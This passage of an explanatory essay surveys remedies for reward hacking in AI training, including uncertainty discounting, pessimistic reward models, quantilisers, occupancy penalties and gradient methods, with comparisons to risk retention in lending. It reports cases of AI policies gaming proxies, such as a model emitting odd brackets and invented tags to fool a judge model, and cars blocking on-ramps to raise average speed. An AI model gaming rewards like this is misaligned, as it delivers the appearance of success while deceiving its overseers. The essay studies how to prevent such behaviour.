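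Like a penalty for losses, CVaR works only if the disaster appears in training or in a simulated test. A developer who tries the insurance seller ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then calculate its CVaR as 4. Even with 1,000 trials, a CVaR for the worst 1% is calculated from only ten results. CVaR also covers only losses that enter the reward, so a pensioner's loss to a fraudulent advert doesn't affect it unless somebody charges the platform for that loss.

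### Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

A designer who can't list the dangers may still know where the reward is unreliable. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimators of an action's value and compares them with scores from three simulated human annotators. The agent then ranks actions by

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\sigma_m + \sigma_h)/2},$$

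where $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the estimators, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among the annotators and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\lambda = 5$, an action with an estimate of 4 and disagreements of 1 and 2 scores 0.47. An action with an estimate of 2 and disagreements of 0.1 scores 1.33, so the agent prefers it.

Singha tested this on grids containing traps that paid a deceptive reward. On the largest grid, the agent visited traps 274 times, 93.6% less than the total of about 4,290 under a standard method. Observed reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2, which was partly intended because most of that reward had come from traps. On the smallest grid, the hidden true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0, so the agent did less harm but still lost points on average.

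The test favoured the method because Singha programmed one annotator to give erratic scores at the traps, which marked them as uncertain. Using only the estimators' disagreement was less effective, but it still cut trap visits on the smallest grid from 16 to 4. Two of the paper's tables give different trap counts for the largest grid, so the percentage is more informative than the totals.

The formula has a more serious problem with losses, because dividing a negative estimate by a large number brings it closer to zero. With the same disagreements as before, an uncertain loss of 10 scores −1.18 and a fairly certain loss of 2 scores −1.33, so the agent would choose the larger, less certain loss. Singha's proofs that the discount is well behaved assume positive estimates. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty instead of dividing would avoid this problem.

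A *pessimistic* reward model includes the caution in its scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* starts with an ordinary reward model and uses it to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each prompt. Further training lowers the scores of those answers relative to ordinary ones, while keeping the model consistent with people's recorded preferences. An answer can then keep a high score only if the preference data support it. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the resulting policy's summaries to human ones.

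| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the pessimistic model led to a policy with a KL divergence of 114 nats from the starting model, compared with 9 nats for the ordinary model with a penalty. The two policies performed almost equally well, so a large divergence doesn't by itself mean that a policy is bad. On film reviews, where the researchers knew the true score, the pessimistic method reached 98.3% and the ordinary method with a penalty reached 91.8%. Both tests used small models.

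The paper also proves that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the data cover well, provided the reward model could represent the true reward. Pessimism helps when several reward functions fit the data but score a new answer differently, though it can't help if they all leave out the same harm, as they would if the people who supplied the preferences never noticed it.

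Developers can also repair a reward after finding an exploit. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers before and after training to reconstruct the reward it seems to have followed. They split that reward into features, find the ones that are unusually strong in known examples of cheating, and retrain the model without them. They report that this reduces reward hacking while keeping other abilities within 3% of the original model's. The method needs examples, so somebody has to discover each kind of cheating first.

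### Picking at random from the best past actions

Designers can limit how much the optimiser relies on the proxy reward instead of correcting it. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* in a 2016 paper. A 10% quantiliser uses the proxy reward to rank the actions that trusted people would take, then picks at random from the top 10%. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, illustrates the problem using the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, where the task doesn't account for whether the system causes a crash.

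A quantiliser that uses the top share $q$ makes any action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was among the trusted people. If those people's actions cause unmeasured harm of $k$ on average, the quantiliser's actions therefore cause at most $k/q$ on average.

Suppose traders' plans have normally distributed profits with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. One plan in 10,000 would cause a crash that costs other people 5,000, so the average harm is 0.5 per plan.

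| Share of plans used | Average profit | Greatest possible average harm | Guaranteed net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top 50% | 8.0 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Top 10% | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Top 5% | 20.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Top 1% | 26.7 | 50 | −23.3 |

If the plans that cause a crash were also the most profitable, an ordinary optimiser would always choose one, at a cost of 5,000. The 10% quantiliser would do so at most once in 1,000 decisions. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the traders is 2.3 nats, but simply limiting KL divergence to 2.3 nats would give much weaker protection, because a policy within that limit could choose such plans about 32% of the time.

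The bound applies to one decision at a time. If a crash takes four steps in a row, a 10% quantiliser applied to each step separately can make each step ten times as likely, and the crash 10,000 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this but needs examples of whole plans. The trusted behaviour must also be safe to begin with. If an imitation of it takes a bad action 1% of the time, a 10% quantiliser may take that action 10% of the time.

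*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on unmeasured benefits. Without one, large benefits among the low-scoring actions could offset large harms among the high-scoring ones. The trusted people's average would then look harmless, but the quantiliser, which favours high-scoring actions, would cause only the harms. Plain imitation is the only strategy with a guarantee when there is no such limit.

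Carey tested quantilisers in three games, using human play as the trusted behaviour. Measured by the true score, they beat a full optimiser in all three games but clearly beat plain imitation in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the pinball game, the only one where the theory guaranteed anything. Limited data may partly explain this, since the top 10% of 380 recorded games is only 38.

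A language model can approximate a quantiliser by writing 100 answers and choosing one of the top ten at random. Training a policy to behave like a quantiliser is harder, and a commenter in a discussion published by Forethought calls it an open problem.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations as well as unfamiliar actions

Small changes in a policy's actions can add up. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that put too much weight on saving money. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time than the base policy eventually left its patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there.

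"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short journey times while people drive normally. In the paper's experiment, self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps. This sped up the traffic already on the motorway but kept the cars behind them from joining it.

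If the correlation is $r$, the true reward improves by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where $G$ is the gain in the proxy and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, $\chi^2$, measures the change in the occupancy measure and grows much faster than KL divergence when rare cases become common. With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if $\chi^2$ is 1. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer rules out harm.

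The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
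| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the chi-squared penalty, the program achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. In language model training, where each answer ends the task, penalising situations is the same as penalising actions. Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence there raised the true reward only from 16.81 to 16.94, compared with a base of 16.37.

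These results probably overstate how well every kind of penalty works, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of $r$. If a rare disaster were missing from the sample, that estimate would be too high and the penalty too weak. The bound also gives no assurance about a policy that reaches situations the base policy never does. The penalty for such a policy is infinite, which rules out unfamiliar improvements as well as unfamiliar dangers.

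### Steering the training process

*Gradient regularisation*, a method from 2026, tries to avoid reward hacking without tying the policy to past behaviour. It assumes that exploits are often narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model's parameters would sharply lower it. Ackermann and colleagues penalise steepness in the reward, which steers training towards broad, flat peaks.

In one experiment, a small model was trained on school mathematics problems, with another small model as the judge. Without any safeguard, the model learned to produce odd brackets and invented tags that the judge wrongly rewarded, and only 1.9% of its answers were correct. Accuracy was 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. Replacing the judge with an exact check of the answers, while keeping gradient regularisation, raised accuracy by about 8 points to 75.7%. In a separate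 task based on human-style preferences, the largest model had a win rate of 59.2% with gradient regularisation and 52.8% with a KL penalty.

The method adds little computing time. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' set-ups, each training update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds either way. The main danger is that the method could encourage reward hacking when an exploit forms a broad peak. Ackermann and colleagues warn of this, although they did not see it happen. The lending program may be such a case, because many slightly different loose lending policies would all earn a high score.

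Deng, Huang and colleagues (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026) first trained a model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they discarded the part of each update that fell outside those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured the true reward with the loophole removed.

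| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Trusted directions (three versions) | 0.52–0.54 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.51–0.53 |

Gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse here, perhaps because the loophole formed a broad peak, though Deng and colleagues did not test this. Their method did not lower the highest true reward, but versions that allowed more directions held off the exploit for only about 200 training steps. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of task. The method also needs clean examples to guide training, which are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder for an outcome that takes years to appear.

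### Making the lender keep some of the risk

Regulators can change who pays for an optimiser's mistakes without changing the optimiser. After the 2008 crisis, American law required most companies that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, though many ordinary home loans are exempt. A company can keep 5% of every tranche or a bottom slice worth 5% of the whole pool, and the choice makes a large difference.

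In the earlier pool of 100 applicants, a careful lender makes 80 loans and has 4 defaults, while a lender paid for volume makes 100 and has 12. If each loan is for 25 and each default loses 10, the 20 extra loans add losses of 80. A lender that keeps 5% of every tranche bears 4 of that, or 0.2 per extra loan, so a modest fee would still make those loans worthwhile. If it instead keeps the bottom slice, worth 125, it bears all 80, or 4 per extra loan.

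A lender that keeps the bottom slice can lose no more than that slice. If house prices collapsed and 40 borrowers defaulted, the pool would lose 400 but the lender would lose only 125. Like a fund manager whose stake takes the first losses, the lender has little reason to guard against losses beyond that amount.

Craig Furfine's 2020 study of commercial property loans found that lenders were stricter under the rule. Borrowers took smaller loans relative to the value of the property and had more income to cover their payments, but they also paid higher interest rates. Borrowers therefore appear to have borne some of the cost of safer lending.

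Keeping part of the risk on its loans (risk retention) changes a lender's incentives but not its beliefs. A lender that expects house prices to keep rising may be willing to keep 5% of a bad pool of mortgages, just as banks held on to mortgage securities before 2008. Deferred bonuses and clawbacks follow the same principle and, as fund management shows, still leave some reward for gambling.

Disclosing positions deals with hidden risk more directly. An investor who can see that a fund of 100 has sold 111 bets on a disaster can learn before the disaster that the fund could lose everything. But the investor must be able to value the positions, and a skilled manager may lose profits when rivals copy the trades. Disclosure also works less well for loans, because loan files omit soft information.

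When the victims are outsiders, a fine can make the company pay for the harm. But liability needs to apply everywhere the optimiser can move the harm, as Taiwan's fines for scam adverts showed.

### Measuring something closer to the goal

Platforms can rank posts by what users say they want instead of what they click on. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, this reduced hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers. Stated preferences also miss harms that people haven't noticed. A platform can survey only a small share of its users about a small share of posts, so it would need a model to predict the other answers. Optimising for those predictions could bring back the original problem.

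Lenders can refit their default models on loans made after incentives changed. Yearly refitting reduced the errors of Rajan and colleagues' subprime model, though large ones remained for 2006 loans. A lender can notice an ordinary change with relatively few new loans. Among 200 loans, a rise in the default rate from 5% to 12% would mean about 24 defaults instead of 10, which is unlikely to be chance. The main drawback is that lenders must wait two years or more for the outcomes.

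Detecting rare disasters takes far more data. A company must observe about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that occurs, on average, once in 10,000. If each event is catastrophic, waiting for one to happen is an unacceptable way to learn about it.

### Unfamiliar situations and lost performance

The remedies differ most in what they do when past records say nothing about a situation.

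| What changes | Does it work in situations absent from past data? | What does it give up? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | CVaR does so only if someone simulates the loss. Discounts and pessimism can, if the estimates disagree. | Almost nothing in the summary test, but most of the observed reward on Singha's largest grid |
| The optimiser | Quantilisers and occupancy penalties avoid such situations. Gradient methods offer no guarantee. | About 15% to 89% of the possible gain in Laidlaw and colleagues' three simulations, and little in the gradient tests |
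| Who bears the loss | Partly, because the lender has a reason to look for new dangers | Higher interest rates for borrowers, and some trading profits |
| The measure | Only once new outcomes arrive | Time, survey costs and possibly some variety of views |

The performance figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies precisely. The gradient methods seem to lose the least performance, but researchers tested them on short tasks with answers they could check. Quantilisers and occupancy penalties protect more firmly against unfamiliar actions because they rule out good ones as well as bad ones.

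A lender that always refuses applicants without payslips turns away some who would have repaid, and it never collects the records that could show they are safe. It could instead lend to 200 applicants without payslips as an experiment and bear the losses itself. If 30% defaulted, with the original values of 1 for a repaid loan and −10 for a default, the experiment would lose 460 but give the lender the data it lacked. A company can learn this way when each mistake is small and the total loss is limited. When an unfamiliar action might crash a market, the only safe choices are to avoid it or to ask a person first.
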